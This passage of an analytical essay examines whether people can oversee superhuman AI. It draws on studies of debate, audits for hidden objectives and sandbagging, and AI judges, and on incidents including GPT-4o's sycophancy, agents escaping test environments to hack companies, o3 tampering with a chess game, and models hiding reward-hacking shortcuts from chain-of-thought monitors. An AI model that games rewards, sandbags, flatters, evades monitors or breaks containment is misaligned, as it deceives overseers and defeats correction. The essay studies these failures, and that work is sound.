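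Alternatively, people may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the gain depended on people having knowledge that the model lacked, and it would shrink as models acquired more knowledge. The bird-image results that Vaccaro and colleagues describe similarly depend on people being better than the AI.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

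Besides checking an AI's answers, an organisation deciding whether to retrain it needs to know what the AI is trying to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find that out. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the software that rated its answers, including exploiting that software's mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

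Three of the four teams found it, and all three had access to the model's internal workings and training data. Some of their tools broke the model's internal activity into patterns that people could interpret, and others let them search the training documents for anything suspicious. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. The tools seem to have made a large difference by giving the teams evidence that did not depend on the model's account. With only four teams, though, some of the difference could be due to skill.

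These teams also knew they were in an exercise, so they had good reason to keep looking. Real auditors may have to decide whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a test closer to that situation. One team trained some models to do badly on purpose in tests of their abilities, and a second team tried to tell these models from ordinary ones. The second team could not reliably tell them apart, partly because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones well.

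### Deferring to the assistant instead

The main objection to relying on assistants is that an overseer who can't judge the system can't judge the assistant either. If the two disagree and neither offers anything she can check, she has to choose between two sources more expert than she is. If she sides with the assistant, she is deferring to it instead of the system. The assistant can still help, because she can delay a decision when the two disagree without knowing which is right. If disagreements are rare, the delays may do little harm.

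But a delay depends on the assistant noticing the error. Suppose that an overseer would catch 40 of a system's 100 errors alone and her assistant would catch 50. Together they catch 70 if their misses are independent, but only 50 if the assistant's catches include all of hers. The 50 they miss may be more dangerous than before, because the assistant has told her that nothing is wrong.

AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether answers are correct, compared single judges with panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' study, increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not improve its accuracy.

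Discussion among similar judges can even favour the wrong answer. When three copies of one model discussed a debate in that study, a judge that was alone in being right switched to the majority's answer more often than one that was alone in being wrong (26% against 18% of the time). In panels of different models, the lone wrong judge switched more often. An overseer should therefore prefer assistants that differ from one another and from the system they check. That may be difficult to arrange if only a few companies can build AI capable enough for the job and they train it on similar data.

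#### Exploiting the judge

Assistants might also learn to win arguments by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, fallacies or extra length. The manipulation moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

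The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical debate might show a smaller effect. If both sides used the same tricks equally well, their effects might cancel out. But a debater with a weak case has more to gain from tricks, and training could teach it which ones work on a particular judge.

Carro and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters to win over a weaker AI judge, the debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call this *judge hacking* and argue that a dishonest debater could win by steering the argument towards questions on which the judge makes predictable mistakes. They suggest that a diverse jury might help, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another.

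A judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they would do against a dishonest AI that chooses the subject of debate. They might be right in 95% of ordinary debates and still be wrong in every debate with such an AI. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed positions, so their results can't show how people would do against this kind of opponent.

Debate can nevertheless make exploitation harder. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes experiments with *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which an AI judge's ratings replace human ones. When researchers trained a single model this way on mathematics problems, the judge's ratings kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When they trained two models to debate each other, an opponent could point out faults that would otherwise have fooled the judge, which reduced the exploitation.

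*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the judge still became less reliable as training went on. Extra rounds of debate helped a deliberately weakened judge more than a stronger one, and they slowed the weakened judge's decline. This is some reason to hope that debate could help a judge who is far less capable than the debaters. But the researchers knew the right answers to the mathematics problems, so they could see when the judge was going wrong. People overseeing a superhuman AI might see only that its ratings were improving.

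### The AI as its own informant

A superhuman system has more information about itself than any other AI does. In a 2017 post also titled *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word more broadly than the 2015 paper does. The AI he describes would accept being switched off, and would also help its overseers work out whether they had built the right AI, keep them informed about its behaviour and help them correct their mistakes. If he is right, overseers would not have to find every error themselves, because the AI would report errors to them.

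Christiano expects this behaviour from an AI that acts on its overseer's current preferences. The overseer would prefer not to be misled, and he thinks an AI could easily predict this without a detailed understanding of everything else she values. A smarter AI should predict it better. He also thinks small flaws would tend to get corrected, because even an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of what she wants would know that she wants the mistake fixed and would help her fix it.

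One objection is that relying on an AI to help people oversee it is circular. People want a right to correct an AI in case it turns out different from what they intended. If they learn about its faults only from the AI, that right protects them only if the AI is honest, because an AI that was hiding faults would also report none.

The objection is strongest when the fault is in the AI's honesty. An AI with other faults can still help its overseers, as long as those faults don't affect what it tells them. For example, a hospital's AI might wrongly believe that the staff care more about short waiting times than about patients' comfort, but still answer truthfully when they ask how it sets priorities. Its answer would then help them find the error. Christiano concedes that if an AI has to learn corrigibility, the learning can fail, and that corrigibility is then not enough protection against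 that kind of failure.

Honesty does not help with mistakes that the AI doesn't know it is making. An extreme example is a thought experiment about a "superintelligent messiah" that sincerely wants to help its followers, who know this. It is also so persuasive that they come to believe whatever it believes. If it became convinced that they should all drink cyanide, it would tell them so openly and they would agree. It would not have lied to them or resisted correction, and it would stop if they asked, but they would no longer want to ask.

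Tests for deception would find nothing wrong with such an AI, because it says what it believes. If corrigibility is defined as following instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, the messiah might not be corrigible at all. But someone would still have to decide which influence is inappropriate. A good teacher also changes what her students believe, and the AI might sincerely think of itself as a good teacher.

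A second AI could argue the other side, unless it had come to share the messiah's belief. Overseers could also keep some of their members from talking to the AI, so that people whose views hadn't changed could review the others' decisions. The messiah's willingness to accept correction would still help somewhat. If it poisoned a few followers and the others were horrified, they could tell it to stop and it would. But they would have no chance to do so if it persuaded everyone to drink the poison at the same time.

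## Flagrant and subtle errors

The followers who saw others drink the poison would not need to be as intelligent as the AI to know something had gone terribly wrong. Overseers of superhuman AI might have this advantage over the judge near Seville, who saw nothing odd about a score that rated González Escarraman's risk as negligible. If an AI emptied people's bank accounts, they would notice and could demand that someone stop it without understanding any of its reasoning.

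### Harm and visibility

A *flagrant* error is one the overseer can recognise without matching the system's expertise, while a *subtle* error looks to her like good work. Whether an error is flagrant or subtle depends on the overseer. A prescription for ten times the usual dose is a flagrant error to a pharmacist but a subtle one to most patients. Either kind of error can do a lot of harm or a little.

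| | Flagrant to the overseer | Subtle to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | A chatbot answers an English question in Finnish | A translated letter is slightly ruder than the original |
| Serious harm | An AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records | A treatment guideline slightly raises a million patients' risk of a heart attack |

A large harm can consist of many small ones, so people who expect serious harm to be obvious may be wrong to assume that few errors belong in the bottom right cell. Suppose the guideline raises each patient's yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.1%. That adds 1,000 heart attacks a year to the 10,000 that would have happened anyway. A doctor with 500 of these patients would expect five and a half heart attacks a year instead of five, and she could not tell which ones the guideline had caused. A health agency with national figures could notice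 the increase, because chance alone would rarely change the total by more than 200 or 300, but it would still have to work out that the guideline was responsible.

A subtle error can also cause flagrant harm. Anyone can see that a bridge has collapsed, but only an engineer could have found the mistake in the drawings. Recognising the collapse helps the overseer prevent the next one.

### Wrong scores and overpriced apartments

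Some of the best evidence that people can correct a faulty algorithm comes from an accident with Allegheny County's child-welfare score. Since August 2016, the score has used county records to rate the risk to children from 1 to 20 for workers on the county's hotline. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of families' histories, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions when the score they saw was right with their decisions when it was wrong.

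When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families agreed with them, opening a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers did less well with false alarms. The tool flagged the highest-risk cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating one. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore overruled 43% of the mistaken flags and at most 34% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of at least 0.2. By comparison, d′ is about 0.8 for scores between 11 and 15 if investigating a case counts as overruling the score.

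These workers had information that did not depend on the score, because they heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started later would have done as well.

The workers could correct the cases without discovering the glitch, and apparently they did not discover it. A worker who hears an alarming call can send someone to the house without asking why the score is low. That may protect the child, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to repair the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data it used, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

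Other people have missed much larger mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with or without a simple statistical model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million, although it had sold for $649,000.

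Participants who saw the model's estimate guessed this apartment's price more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people who had no model. The estimate had evidently pulled them towards a price they would otherwise have found too high. Showing them the formula made their guesses even worse, although they could then see the $350,000 for each bathroom on the screen. The model helped on ordinary apartments, so participants had some reason to trust it.

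In the last experiment, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's inflated estimates, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a significant disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the extra bathrooms. The participants were online workers paid a small flat fee, and estate agents might have done better. But the model's mistake was about as easy to understand as such mistakes can be, and people still partly missed it until they were told that the combination of rooms was unusual.

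An overseer may therefore miss an error that she is able to recognise. The clearly dangerous command that most of Anthropic's testers approved was flagrant in the same sense. The people who wrote the message about bathrooms knew in advance where the model would go wrong. Overseers of a superhuman AI could prepare similar warnings about its known weaknesses, but they would need another way to notice weaknesses they didn't know about.

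### Errors that show up only in a pattern

An error that is subtle in any single case can be flagrant across many cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study from the University of Washington, people chose between job candidates with the help of an AI. When the AI was racially biased, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models. Without an AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, so their own preferences do not explain the result.

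The participants either did not notice the bias or noticed it and went along with it. If the candidates are similarly qualified, any one recommendation looks reasonable, and a recruiter could learn little even from ten. Suppose she chooses between a white and a Black candidate ten times and picks the white candidate seven times. An unbiased recruiter would pick the white candidate seven or more times about 17% of the time by chance. If a company's records show that the white candidate was picked in 70 out of 100 such choices, chance is a very poor explanation, because it would produce 70 or more less than once in 10,000 times.

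A company that reviews its records can therefore see a bias that none of its recruiters could see, much as the economists could see which bail judges were doing harm. But it has to know what to count. Many employers already count applicants by race. If a superhuman AI favoured candidates who would later be easy for it to influence, the pattern might be just as strong, but no personnel department records how easily an AI could influence each applicant.

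### Misbehaviour that developers corrected

Developers have already corrected advanced AI systems after people noticed flagrant misbehaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too geared towards pleasing users. It flattered them and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode, reports that ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

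Users complained, and OpenAI was watching their feedback. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions.

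This was partly a failure to give weight to people who had noticed something. It also shows that whether an error is flagrant depends on who is overseeing. A flattering reply may seem excellent to the person it flatters and alarming to everyone else, so trial users were badly placed to detect flattery. OpenAI thinks similar approval helped cause the problem, because the company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

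In May 2026 Google's Gemini reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked into three companies. Google confirmed this in September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In each case the developer had relied on limits that failed to contain the agent. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, a critical essay on such incidents, Ward (2026) argues that a person could always switch off the safeguards.

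The break-ins were flagrant in that anyone can tell an AI should not have broken into a company's computers, even without understanding how it did so. But people can only recognize an error they know about, and the public learned about Gemini's four months later. Google may have noticed much sooner. An outside regulator with the power to stop a test could not have acted until someone told it.

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that ordinary people can prompt the correction of a system that knows far more than they do about most subjects. It is weak evidence about how many serious errors are flagrant, though, because errors that nobody noticed are not counted.

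#### Estimating what nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors remain by adapting a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. Together they have found 70, so an estimated 30 remain.

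The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose an AI has made 100 errors, of which 40 are flagrant and 60 subtle. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding a given flagrant error and a 10% chance of finding a given subtle one. Each would find about 42 errors, and about 33 would appear on both lists. The formula would then estimate a total of about 53 errors. The reviewers would have found about 51 different errors between them, so they would think only about two remained. In fact about 49 would remain, nearly all of them subtle.

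The two reviewers' lists would overlap heavily because both reviewers had found the flagrant errors. Agreement between overseers can therefore make it seem that few errors remain hidden.

### Noticing too late

An overseer may notice even a flagrant error too late to undo its effects. OpenAI could restore the earlier model, but it could not take back the advice people had already followed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Most of them probably weren't harmed, and five days is a fast response for a large company. But an AI that worked 50 times as fast as its overseers, as in Aguirre's comparison, would do 250 days of work in the same five days.

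A delay in stopping a harm matters most when the harm spreads. Suppose the number of people affected doubles every day. If overseers notice the harm when it has reached 100 people and need three days to stop it, it will have reached 800. Responding one day sooner would halve that number, but judging the AI's reasoning better would not change it. Preparation can therefore help even overseers who will never match the system's expertise. For example, they could decide in advance who may shut the system down, and practise the shutdown.

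Preparation does not help with a harm that is already permanent when it becomes visible. If the first flagrant sign is that the AI has disabled its stop button, its overseers will recognise the problem but be unable to act. The value of a right to correct the AI therefore depends on how likely such an irreversible loss is.

### Whether superhuman AI would make flagrant errors

A more capable system should remove many of its own flagrant errors. It could presumably detect any mistake that its overseer can recognise without special expertise, and fix it before she sees it. Its remaining errors would then be mostly subtle. Suppose one system makes 60 flagrant errors and 40 subtle ones, and a better system makes 5 flagrant errors and 30 subtle ones. An overseer who catches every flagrant error and no subtle ones catches 60% of the first system's errors and 14% of the better system's, even though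 the number she misses falls from 40 to 30.

This reasoning applies to a system that is trying to do what its overseers want. A system with other aims might do something flagrantly harmful on purpose. It would also have a reason to avoid being caught, so it could keep its harmful actions subtle for as long as people were able to correct it. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about an agent that predicts what its overseer will inspect applies to such a system. Training on human approval can also make errors harder to notice, even when the system has no plan to hide them, because it can make wrong answers more convincing.

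Overseers of a superhuman AI also lose a common warning sign, a result that seems too good to be true. Ward describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. Anyone who knew how strong Stockfish is would have been suspicious of a win, even without seeing the record of the game. But people expect a superhuman AI to do what nobody else can, so its overseers would have much less reason to suspect cheating if it announced an astonishing result.

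### Correcting the signs of a problem

Correction can itself make errors less visible. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Models sometimes earn a high score in training without doing the task properly, and they often mention these shortcuts in their reasoning. Developers may be tempted to train models not to mention them, which can make the shortcuts harder to detect.

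In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google discussed the effect in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, when it released the Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

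But features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% by the end. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 888 | 801 |
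| Shortcuts it does not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

If an overseer read all the reasoning and caught every shortcut the model mentioned, the share of shortcuts she caught would fall from 89% to 64%. The number she missed would roughly quadruple, even though she was as careful as before. If she judged the model's progress by how often the telltale words appeared, she would also become more confident in the model.

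Google compared this run with a similar one in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. In that second run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, because a model may learn more of them during training anyway. The run with the penalty was also small, and Google did not use it to produce any released model.

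Developers could respond by leaving the reasoning alone, which is Google's policy. They could also correct the cause, for example by rewriting tasks so that shortcuts no longer earn a high score. Both approaches preserve the evidence that overseers need, but only if developers manage to follow them. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of training pressure in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It was at least the second such accident at the company.

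When an overseer stops finding errors after a correction, the system may therefore have stopped making them, or it may still be making errors that no longer show. Researchers could tell the difference in Google's run because they could look for signs of shortcuts in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. If nobody could check the work independently, an overseer would be unable to tell which had happened.

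## Whether higher stakes make overseers better

Overseers who can't easily tell whether a system has stopped making errors might still check it more carefully when a mistake could be catastrophic. Few people would approve an AI's plan for running a power grid as casually as a paid tester approves a command in a practice project. If overseers of superhuman AI were much more careful than the people who check risk scores, the record on narrow algorithms would lead us to underestimate how well they would oversee it.

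However, the stakes in that record are already high. The judge near Seville was deciding whether to protect a woman from a husband who had choked her. Much higher stakes would make up for the causes of failure only if they produced much better overseers. They could make individuals more attentive or lead institutions to spend more on review. But they could also make oversight worse, because people who stand to gain from a very valuable system will push harder to go ahead with it.

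### Attention

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias among students in a simple flight simulator. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which half of 80 volunteers had an automated aid and the rest had only the flight instruments. In some situations, those with the aid responded to problems far less often. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the three psychologists found that students made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis, cites this study as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that much of the research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, not with machines.

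By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible that the experiment could add little. If so, raising the stakes helps less once they are high, which weakens the case for relying on very high stakes to improve oversight.

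In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be wrong on about half of the puzzles. Participants often adopted its answers with little scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call *cognitive surrender*.

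In one of their experiments, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Another 212 people received neither the reward nor the feedback. The first two rows of the table cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
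| Rejected the chatbot's right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved a puzzle without access to the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Regular users who answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 26.8% | 40.6% |

The first two rows give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and d′ rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, so people became much better at telling bad advice from good, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the bad advice. When the chatbot was wrong, its regular users did worse than participants who had to solve a puzzle without it.

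We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reward, because Shaw and Nave did not test it separately from the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Larger rewards might have had larger effects. The third row suggests that people improved partly because they tried harder, solved more puzzles themselves and could then see that the chatbot was wrong. An overseer who couldn't solve the problem however hard she tried would not benefit this way. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, whose questions were much harder, became more confident in wrong answers even when each right answer earned them $15.

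Radiology offers a more realistic test, because radiologists know that missing a cancer could kill someone. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers added to their ordinary work, but only 12% in a study session where cancers were common. How often cancers appeared probably affected their performance more than the stakes did.

These studies show that people with serious responsibilities still make the errors that higher stakes are supposed to prevent. They don't rule out that stakes help, since pilots and radiologists might do even worse if nothing depended on them.

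### Resources

When a decision matters enough, an institution can hire better people and give them more time. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that in November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that its unreleased Claude models had helped find. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are very hard to navigate without a key, and its designers intend it to withstand quantum computers. A serious flaw in it could expose a lot of private data.

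Anthropic had shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November. The main result was a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice systems. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The assessment concludes that, against two current US standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few for it to break the weakest versions of the standards. The panel used AI models to help make this estimate.

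This is about as good as oversight of an AI's work gets, but the conditions were favourable because Anthropic volunteered the results and the panel could ask a precise question about them. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), a computer had also checked the proofs, so the panel could concentrate on what the results meant. The panel expected the attack to improve soon, but it still could not say whether later versions would threaten the standards.

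An earlier case shows what experts can miss without such help. Experts had reviewed HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, in two rounds since 2022, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers then used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. Anthropic privately showed the attack to HAWK's designers, who had weeks to check it. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public. Experts could confirm the flaw within weeks after missing it for years, which suggests that resources help more with checking a known objection than with finding one.

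Resources also run out if important results arrive too quickly. If a superhuman AI produced a result like the lattice attack every working day, and each one occupied a panel of 21 experts for two weeks, ten panels, or 210 experts in total, would have to work at the same time. An institution could pay them, but there may not be 210 people in the world with the right knowledge and enough time.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied the less precise question of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data, and METR took no payment from the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models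 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times, so even this much access left considerable uncertainty.

It did allow METR to find something that the public could not have. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that a private version of the same report called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models at the time were low, but says the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

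To find this, METR needed access to a document and time to read it, but did not need to be more capable than any AI. Regulators may be able to find many of the facts they would need to decide whether to stop an AI's development in the same way, and higher stakes could justify giving them the same access.

### Pressure to go ahead

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a removal mattered to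 its conclusions, but outside experts can't check those parts of its reasoning.

Competition therefore weakened the review, and higher stakes were part of the reason. The more AI speeds up research, the more a rival would gain from learning how, and the more important the same evidence becomes to the public. A law could resolve this conflict by letting a regulator see the full report in confidence, and Mowshowitz suggests Congress should demand to see it.

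Outside reviewers may also have little time before a release. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR called its assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR does not attribute these limits to a deadline, so they are weaker evidence of pressure than the redactions.

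Other reviews come too late to affect a model's release. In May 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had emerged since the release. The delay probably did no harm this time, but an objection raised that late could not have prevented a disaster.

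Higher stakes don't necessarily lead to a longer review, even when a company weighs costs and benefits carefully. Suppose a new AI has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, and each week of review halves that chance. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, of which the company would pay $5 billion, and each week of delay costs the company $150 million. The first week of review lowers the company's expected losses by $200 million, but a second would lower them by only $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company stops after one week. If it had to pay for the whole disaster, it would keep reviewing for five weeks.

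If everything becomes ten times larger, including the cost of delay, the company still stops after one week, because the benefit of further review has grown no faster than its cost. Higher stakes lengthen the review only if the harm the company would have to pay for grows faster than the cost of waiting. Making the company liable for more of the harm would also lengthen the review.

Having less time to review also seems to harm people's own judgment, without making them noticeably more deferential. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 33% of the puzzles, compared with 47% for people without a time limit. They followed the chatbot's wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without a limit.

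Companies can try to protect a decision from pressure by making it in advance, for example by promising to pause if a model crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour such thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that good evidence can justify relaxing a rule, but thinks the bar should be much higher when a decision is imminent.

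### Too few disasters to learn from

Shaw and Nave told some participants after every puzzle whether their answer was right. People overseeing an AI that could cause an irreversible disaster would rarely find out whether their decisions were right. If they approve a dangerous system and are lucky, nothing happens, and they may conclude that they judged it well. If they stop a system that would have been harmless, they never see how it would have behaved, much as bail judges never learn what the people they detained would have done.

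Suppose a careful overseer lets a disaster through in 1% of her decisions, and a careless one in 4%. After 20 decisions, the careful overseer has an 82% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 44% chance. If an overseer was equally likely to be either kind at the start, 20 decisions without a disaster would raise the probability that she is careful to only 65%. It would therefore be hard to tell which overseers to reward and which to replace.

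Rare disasters also make it hard to decide how much caution is reasonable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected, and when the harm is irreversible, the most conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself.

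Overseers can learn from less serious events instead. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment without doing much damage shows which safeguards failed, and a practice shutdown shows how long a real one would take. These substitutes work as long as the disaster would resemble the smaller event, but overseers learn little from them about a disaster with a different cause, or about an AI that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

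Higher stakes can therefore overturn only part of the third premise. They could justify employing enough reviewers and giving them time, authority and access to a company's records, which would address several reasons oversight of narrow algorithms fails. But this works only if someone can make the company wait when waiting is expensive. Higher stakes do much less to reduce deference to a better system or make up for a lack of independent information, because more effort will not close a large capability gap, and neither will hiring if no human has the necessary expertise.

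## What a right to correct is worth when overseers often fail

If neither AI assistants nor higher stakes make overseers reliable, people could end up with a right to correct superhuman AI but often fail to use that right well. The argument's fourth premise is that such a right is worth little. This needs to be checked by calculating how much harm the right would prevent, because even an overseer who rarely succeeds may prevent a lot of harm when she does.

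### The value of stopping an output

Suppose a share q of a system's outputs is bad. The overseer stops a share h of the bad outputs (her hit rate) and a share f of the good ones (her false-alarm rate). When she stops a bad output she averts a loss L, and when she stops a good one she forgoes a benefit B. The probability that an output is bad and she stops it is qh, and the probability that it is good and she stops it is (1 − q)f. Compared with letting everything through, her right to stop outputs is therefore worth, on average,

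qhL − (1 − q)fB

per output.

A very poor overseer might stop 10% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. Her d′ is about 0.36, less than half that of the very experienced radiologists. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad and each good output brings a benefit of 1. If each bad output causes a loss of 1,000, her right to correct is worth about +0.95 per output. If the loss is only 10, her right is worth about −0.04, and everyone would be better off if she left the system alone. The break-even point is a loss of about 50.

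So the fourth premise is false as a general claim, since a right to correct can be valuable even if its holder misses nine bad outputs in ten. But those nine still get through, however harmful they are, so the system can still be very dangerous.

Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether a medical test is worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer. Ten per cent of the men have the cancer. The test detects 40% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By that standard, testing 100 men is as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies, even though the test misses six cancers in ten.

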